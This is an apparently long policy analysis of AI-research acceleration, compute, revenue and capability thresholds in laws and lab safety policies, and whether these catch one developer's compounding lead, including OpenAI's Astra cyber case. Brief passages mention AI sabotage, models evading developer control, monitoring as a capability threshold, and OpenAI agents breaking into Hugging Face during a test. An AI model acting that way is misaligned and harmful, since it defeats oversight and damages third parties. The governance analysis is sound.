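Estimates of the effect on productivity vary widely. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the code was no wordier than before and that each line was as useful. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

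In METR's May survey, people estimated that AI had raised the value of their own work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5-fold a year later. METR has reasons to distrust such answers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

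### One company's speed and its lead

METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It drew on surveys, about 15 interviews, benchmark scores, and data on training and spending on AI agents. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

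Anthropic's own estimates had been more cautious. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, as thezvi recounts. METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers for the risk report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company had told investors by November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for a doubled pace, based on what it expected from future models.

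The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. One of the models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that, he finds that the trend is only 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers that METR relied mainly on evidence the public can't see. This is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but outsiders still can't tell whether 1.4 or 2 is right. All of these figures also describe tasks that are easy to grade, and research may include a lot of work that isn't.

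Whether one developer is pulling ahead depends on how its progress compares with its competitors' over the same period. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had both been advancing by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and only Anthropic sped up, to 1.9 times that pace. After a year it would have gained about 13 points on OpenAI, equivalent to a sevenfold advantage in algorithmic efficiency. No such gap has appeared between their released models, and the two companies' best models have the same score on Parekh's scoreboard. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

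The rest of the industry may have sped up as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the field in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which several developers had by then.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much of an advantage a better internal model could bring. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, so if AI speeds up only the software part, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra guesses that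 AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times with their best internal model, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Suppose a leader really gains 12 times and a follower with a model like Mythos 5 gains 6 times. The leader then makes discoveries 1.41 times as fast as the follower. If half of all progress before these gains came from growth in training compute, and neither company has sped up that growth, the leader progresses about 1.3 times as fast overall.

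In the three months before the follower had an equally good model, the leader would gain slightly less than a month. If it always stayed one such model ahead, it would gain about three and a half months in a year. This would be substantial compounding, but diffusion could cancel it, and the self-reports used for this estimate are probably too high. In METR's first trial, programmers overestimated their own speed even on familiar projects.

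Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. If a new model brings the 1.3-fold advantage in the example, Anthropic loses about four days of progress during each 14-day wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical that any of this is a sacrifice, since nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule or the delay.

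The outside experts who reacted to METR's assessment mostly discussed how soon superintelligence might arrive and whether people could control it. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% this year, said the findings made him think superintelligence within one or two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Neither forecast covers whether one company would get there far ahead of the others. METR surveyed people about their own productivity, and it assessed only a single company. Korinek and Vipra studied concentration directly, but they finished before AI agents did much research.

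Amodei's figures suggest that the gap may be growing between countries even if it isn't growing between American companies. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Anthropic is six to twelve months ahead of the large Chinese ones. That range includes Epoch AI's average of seven months for the American lead since 2023, so the lag may hardly have changed. But if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the same lag in months is now a larger gap in capability.

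## The lines drawn in laws and company safety policies

Legislators and AI companies wrote the triggers now in use with particular disasters in mind, such as an engineered epidemic or a major cyberattack. The triggers in laws are mostly quantities an outsider can check, such as training compute and revenue, while those in company policies are mostly model capabilities, which the companies assess themselves.

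### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. A developer with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach this threshold in about 29 days.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act covers harms that could spread widely, including damage to public health, security and fundamental rights.

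The Act uses compute as a proxy for identifying models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can argue that its model lacks such abilities despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

California's SB 53 sets its line at 10^26 operations, ten times the European line, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year would go from the European line to the Californian one in about 20 months. Developers who train models above the Californian line must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert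 an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death.

SB 53 defines the harm it targets much more narrowly than the European law does. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But the amount of compute triggers the duties, so nobody has to show first that a model could do any of this.

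*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing thresholds on compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and a regulator can check the estimate without testing the model. Large runs are so expensive that a high threshold exempts nearly all developers. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but they don't think it should determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.

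### Revenue

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained a model above the compute line and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, including models it hasn't released.

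The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million in March doesn't count as large until the following January. A start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money before it has many customers has only the lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same scope as California's law. An earlier version would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, but the final version uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue condition. These conditions exist mainly to spare small companies the paperwork, since revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than of whether its model is dangerous.

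California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the safety framework it has published, so a line that a company chose for itself can become enforceable. But companies decide which of their lines to include in that framework. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current law, and it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. That document has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it has no separate tier for AI that improves itself.

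### Dangerous abilities

A compute line applies to a model whether or not it can do anything harmful. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare two more direct alternatives in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company could limit risk itself, such as the yearly probability that its model contributes to a thousand deaths, or it could draw an ability line based on tests of what the model can do. A risk limit would be the most principled, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, and ability tests are more dependable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help decide where the ability lines should go, and then making most decisions by the ability lines.

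The companies have mostly followed the second half of this advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two lines for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.

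At the lower line, Anthropic promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft. At the higher line, it extends these protections to more kinds of request. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, including security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but doesn't commit to meeting that recommendation on its own. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate.

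Anthropic's policy also has a threshold that depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage if it were inclined to. For now, Anthropic thinks this is most relevant to models used inside AI companies, where they might influence how their successors are trained.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The High level for biology resembles Anthropic's lower line, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The company's leaders make the decisions after an internal Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendations. The framework is meant to prevent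 harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the line in SB 53.

Google DeepMind calls its lines critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For the first three, a model reaches a level when it gives people enough additional help to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alarms slightly below each level, so its tests should give some warning. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company has to make a written case that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, which its own governance bodies review.

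These policies don't all cover the same dangers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for cyberattack abilities, while Anthropic's policy has no separate one, so the same new ability could trigger formal duties at one company and none at another.

### What happened when Astra crossed a line

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many important, well-protected systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

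OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Without waiting to be certain, it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

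The evidence became much stronger over the following weeks. Astra got a perfect score on a test that involved turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra also worked with experts to break out of a well-protected browser and take control of the computer running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported these results on 1 September, when the company declared Astra Critical.

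OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. The Critical level required OpenAI to have enough safeguards, and OpenAI judged that it did. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the public a version with these restrictions and gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

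It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the threshold. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve security. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The new monitoring also adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

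In the same August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect future models. It doesn't appear to have published a new version by the start of December. In September, it applied the existing Critical definition to Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from research to release.

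OpenAI has proposed limits that all developers would share. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The plan would also limit how far AI could surpass people, though this limit could rise as safety methods improved.

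OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is another form of the validation loss discussed earlier. If the loss is L, perplexity is e^L, so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would have trouble comparing their figures and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

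### AI that speeds up research

All three companies also set thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research. These thresholds come closest to measuring the process behind a software intelligence explosion, though each company compares its progress with a different baseline.

| Company and line | What counts as crossing | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher in effect gains a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
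| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | The pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress becomes substantially faster because of AI | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The human team |
| Anthropic, substitution | AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | The present staff |
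| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve at twice the rate | The fastest extended progress without much help from AI |

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is the most detailed. For it to be met, the company must "observe or expect" the rate of progress to double. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The baseline must cover at least three generations of models, so that it doesn't rest on one unusually good release.

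The doubling applies to progress, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified this after readers misunderstood the February version of the policy. Suppose compute grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. A gain of 18 times, twice the ordinary gain, would be only about 1.3 ordinary years of progress. OpenAI's fivefold pace, if it lasted a whole year, would mean a gain of about 59,000 times on the same scale.

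The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. Epoch's index, for example, rose about 7 points a year before April 2024 and about 14 afterwards. If the earlier period is the baseline, 14 points a year is a doubling, although that wouldn't count if AI had contributed little to the increase. If the later period is the baseline, a developer has to reach 28 points a year. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so it has more room for judgement than either of its competitors.

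If a model crosses Anthropic's line, the company is committed to a long list of work, but not to stopping. It plans to do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, keep records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for signs of trouble, and regularly examine Claude's behaviour. If Anthropic publishes a risk report on a model that has crossed the line, and redacts so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

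The word "expect" allowed Anthropic to tell investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, as Zinner points out, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the threshold can refer to the company's overall pace as well as to a particular model. But the requirement for an outside reviewer applies only if a model has crossed it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed a large acceleration immediately and might miss one again.

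A rule that applies to every new model would not require measuring acceleration. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation on the pace of AI development. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, though Amodei says this may increase.

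### When Anthropic would wait for its rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company changed this commitment because stopping alone would make it fall behind and could let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and that it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

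The new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the policy's line for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and release until it has done so or no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

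Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model in March and is confident that its closest rival needs until September. It has to hold back while it works on the safety argument. If it learns in June that the rival will finish in July, the commitment can lapse even though the argument isn't complete. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a larger lead gives the leader more room for caution.

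The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months or by any measure of capability. Anthropic decides whether it has one, and acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell. At the start of December, its best models and OpenAI's were nearly level on public rankings, so clear evidence of a lead would have to come from unreleased models or from knowledge of its rivals' plans. Anthropic can still pause for other reasons, and Amodei described the six-week delay to its next large training run as voluntary.

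If Anthropic can be confident that other developers are following strict safety practices, it has also committed to trying to meet the recommendations that it considers too burdensome to follow alone. If its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already just as risky, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

OpenAI's policy also accounts for competitors, but only to allow weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework would first require OpenAI to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

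## Whether fixed lines would catch a growing lead

These triggers weren't designed to measure how far one developer is ahead of another. A trigger can still register a lead if whatever creates the lead also takes the developer over the line. The table compares a sudden jump by one developer with a lead that compounds.

| Trigger | One developer jumps ahead | One developer's lead compounds |
|---|---|---|
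| Training compute | The developer crosses the line only if the jump comes from a much larger training run, not from a better method | All frontier developers cross early and stay above the line, however the gap changes |
| Company size | The developer crosses only once the jump brings in money, unless it was already above the line | Money is part of the feedback, but a company crosses only once, usually long before it dominates |
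| Dangerous ability | Outsiders can get a warning if the tests cover the ability that jumps | Developers cross one after another, and the interval between them is the lag at that point |
| Rate of progress | The developer crosses if the speed-up is large and lasts | A slightly faster leader never crosses, while all developers cross if they speed up together |

Ability lines work best against a jump, because a company can place one just below an ability it worries about. OpenAI's first warning about Astra's cyber abilities came 27 days before the release and gave the company time to tighten its security. But someone has to choose the right ability in advance, and the change that matters most for a lead may not happen at any particular point. The Federation of American Scientists brought together members of Congress and security experts to discuss advanced AI, and its summary (FAS, 2026) describes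 risks that emerge as AI systems reason better, not at a single technological milestone. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball says he thinks the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and that most of it will take place out of public view.

Even a well-placed line doesn't show who is pulling away if every developer crosses it within months of the others. The dates when they cross it would be more informative. If all companies tested their internal models for the same abilities and published when each one passed, the intervals between those dates would show how the lags changed over time. But the companies use different definitions and baselines, so their dates can't be compared. A regulator would also need to know the pace of progress, because when the whole field speeds up, a steady lag in time can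 hide a widening gap in ability.

A revenue threshold doesn't distinguish between companies that are both above it. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 66 times California's $500 million threshold, and OpenAI's was about 45 times. The law treats both as large developers and would still do so if one became ten times the size of the other.

### A lead that stays under the line

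Suppose two developers are level and each normally doubles its software efficiency every six months. One of them then gets enough help from its own models to work 1.5 times as fast, while AI doesn't speed up the other at all. The faster developer now doubles its efficiency every four months. After a year, its efficiency has grown 8 times and its rival's 4 times. The faster developer is therefore 2 times as efficient as its rival after one year, 4 times after two and 8 times after three, by which time the rival is 18 months behind at its own pace.

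Neither developer reaches a line like Anthropic's, which requires progress to become twice as fast. The leader may be further from that line than it seems, because the line covers all progress in capabilities, including progress from more compute. If compute growth normally accounts for half of progress and stays the same, making software progress 1.5 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.25 times as fast.

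The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let the leader work at s times the normal pace and the follower at f times. If they start level, the leader's efficiency after t years, divided by the follower's, is

2^(2(s − f)t).

The gap depends on the difference between s and f, but a rate trigger looks at only one of them at a time.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Who meets a twofold line | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 3 years |
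|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | Neither | 2 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | Neither | 3.5 | 42 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | Leader | 2 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Both | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, both developers cross the line although neither gains on the other. Lowering the line to 1.5 would cover the first row, but it would also produce more crossings unrelated to a lead. A developer at 1.4 times the normal pace would stay below the new line and still pull ahead by a factor of 1.7 a year.

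With real compounding, the leader would speed up as its lead grew, so it might eventually reach the twofold line, but much of the lead would already exist by then. If the leader's pace rose steadily from normal to double over four years while the follower's stayed the same, the leader would be 16 times as efficient as the follower when it reached the line.

Outsiders might notice very little in the meantime. Ball compares them to someone at the roadside who sees one Bugatti pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The second is 1.5 times as fast, but both just look extremely fast.

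Something like the opposite error may already have happened. When Anthropic told investors that it had met its twofold line, its best released models were about level with OpenAI's, so meeting the line didn't show whether Anthropic was pulling ahead.

### Problems with counting compute

Training compute has attracted more criticism than any other trigger. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper adds that a model below a line can be as capable as one above it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, distillation gives a developer similar abilities with much less compute, and fine-tuning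 typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training.

A fixed compute threshold can cover a follower but miss a leader with better algorithms. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations with the follower's methods. A leader whose methods are 8 times as efficient needs only 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of California's 10^26 threshold, so only the follower would have to publish a report before releasing its model. In practice, leaders tend to train very large models and will usually be above the threshold anyway, but that doesn't show that their methods are better.

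Toby Ord raised a different problem. Inference compute is the calculation a model does when people use it, and a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Take a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and give it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. In powers of ten, its effective training compute is

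24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8.

The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, well above both the European and the Californian lines.

Ord notes that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, so an old model can't necessarily make use of 100,000 times as much compute. But he found that developers were quickly raising this limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might already outperform a system trained with 10^26 operations while staying below that threshold.

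A developer doesn't have to spend so much on every task. Ord expects that someone might at first use a very large amount of inference on a few important problems. A company with spare chips would most obviously choose the problems holding up its own research. It could solve them sooner than its rivals and use the results in its next model without a training run that crossed any line. These gains would compound as in the 1.5-times example.

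Inference can also help followers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that inference lets smaller models imitate larger ones, which narrows the gap between closed and open-weight models. Ord, however, expects open-weight models to become less useful if each user has to pay for a lot of inference. Both effects are plausible, because a small laboratory could reach the leader's level on a few problems but would need a great many chips to do so on thousands at once.

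Compute is also hard to count in practice. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate training data, or the compute it lost when a run failed and had to restart. They also ask what should happen if a model above the line discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the line. Someone would have to decide whether the new model counts because of its origin, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. Automated research could make such cases common.

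A fixed line covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator that must review 165 models has less time for the two or three that might be pulling ahead.

### What defenders of compute lines answer

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler call compute one tool among many. They consider it misguided to argue over whether thresholds based on a model's abilities are better, since regulators can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, adds that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Regulators could therefore find them without testing every model.

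That argument was stronger before reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025) explains that while progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track chips to see who was scaling up and could roughly predict how capable the result would be. They would lose both abilities if models like o1-mini became typical.

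Critics and defenders have suggested several changes. Ord considers adding a second line, at perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though he warns that this would complicate the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends lines that move over time and clearer rules for counting. Heim and Koessler see promise in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. A leader with methods 8 times as efficient would then not stay under the line just because it needed less compute. But to make the adjustment, a regulator would need to know how efficient the leader's methods were, which the leader would want to keep secret.

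By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training compute is still useful for deciding which models to look at first but isn't enough to base a whole system of regulation on. But neither the Californian nor the European threshold depends on how much inference a developer uses.

### When a restriction keeps an ability in a few hands

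A trigger can also increase a lead. If a model seems too dangerous for general release, its developer usually withholds it from the public and may share it with a few partners. This makes misuse less likely, but it also means that only the developer and those partners have the model's capabilities.

Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected partners, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. There is good reason to restrict access to a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser, because the browser's makers need time to fix them before attackers get the same tool. But while the restriction lasts, the developer decides whose software gets early protection, and its partners hold a tool that could also be used for attack.

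Restrictions on research ability affect a developer's lead more directly. If a company uses an unrestricted model for its own research but sells only a restricted version, its rivals can't buy the tool that is speeding up the company's work. Limits like the one that kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Anthropic's strongest model may still have sound safety reasons.

Restrictions don't always help the leader, because they also reduce its sales. In the earlier example, being ahead added 0.20 a year to the gap growth rate k and diffusion subtracted 0.25. Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it, which might reduce the amount diffusion subtracts to 0.15. But if losing revenue and customer data also reduced the amount being ahead adds to 0.08, k would fall from −0.05 to −0.07, and the gap would close faster. Amodei's unverified claim that Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding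 Mythos back would fit this case.

Protecting models against theft raises a similar problem, though it burdens the leader less. Better security is among the most useful duties in the existing laws and policies, because a stolen model could reach people who would remove its safeguards. But it also closes off one way for followers to catch up.

Governments can produce the same concentration by blocking releases. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it hadn't specified. If a blocked developer can still use its model internally, the block limits customers' access but not the developer's research. Rivals with frontier models of their own might lose little, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack within weeks. Everyone else would have to wait longer for access.

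### Whether this counts as a failure

The case for the existing lines is that legislators and companies wrote them to prevent misuse and loss of control, which can be disastrous whichever developer leads. A developer in fifth place can train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the harm would be the same even if four other companies had stronger models. A trigger that covers all five companies regardless of their order therefore works as intended.

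A lead isn't necessarily harmful. It may simply reflect a better product, and it may give a careful developer time to test its models. Requiring every safety rule to address the distribution of power could make the rules harder to agree on and enforce. On this view, a growing lead is outside the scope of laws against epidemics or cyberattacks, and those laws shouldn't have to address it.

This defence is convincing for the laws but less so for the company policies, because some of them depend on who is ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on whether it has a significant lead, and OpenAI can weaken its safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model. To apply these rules, both companies need to know how advanced their rivals' models are, but none of their triggers measures that. A safeguard against misuse could therefore lapse because a company was wrong about its lead.

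### Measuring the feedback

Sytsma advises watching for the point at which developers stop converging and start to diverge, and not only for capability milestones. He suggests tracking how fast deployment is growing, how heavily the leader is investing in hardware, and how much its models improve from use. He also recommends preparing responses in advance, because there may be less time to act than governments normally take to make policy.

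His indicators cover the slower ways for a lead to compound. They do not measure how strongly better technology speeds up the leader's own technological progress, although this self-reinforcement was present in 96% of the hundredfold gaps in his simulations. A government that tracked only the three suggested measures could miss the most dangerous process in his model.

The missing measure would have to come largely from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the possible signs of automated research into general measures of AI ability, benchmarks for AI research itself, and evidence from within AI companies. The first two are easier to publish, but the third is more useful for comparing developers because it can include unreleased models and show whether they are changing how people work.

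Companies already release some of this evidence, but in forms that are hard to use. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* reports OpenAI's statement that its staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions. This shows that the feedback exists but not how strong it is. Anthropic's index puts a number on how much research Claude leads, but a company could change its score by dividing the same project into different tasks. If every developer reported 26%, the index would also give no reason to expect one of them to pull ahead.

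Nobody can yet measure the strength of the feedback well enough to use it as a legal trigger. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead on Epoch's index. After a year, the gap would be 5.5 points if k is 0.1 and 4.5 points if k is −0.1. Either change is much smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score. A regulator might have to wait years for a clear answer, but if it acted on a single reading, it would often restrict a company whose lead was about to shrink.

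Measuring the parts of k would be more practical than estimating k from benchmark scores. A regulator could ask each company what share of its compute goes to research, how much faster its staff finish comparable projects with the newest internal model than with the best model a rival can buy, and how long it holds models before releasing them. None of these measures would show by itself that a lead was compounding. If all three moved in one company's favour for a year while its rivals' figures stayed flat, the regulator would have reasonable grounds to look more closely, but not to impose penalties.

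Publishing such figures could help other developers speed up, and Anthropic has withheld some of its evidence for that reason. Someone who worries mainly about concentration might welcome the speedup because it would narrow the gap, but it would also make the whole field move faster. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid the problem if the regulator could keep them secret.

### Rules for the whole company

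Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, in which a bank's size can determine its duties because a failure anywhere in the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

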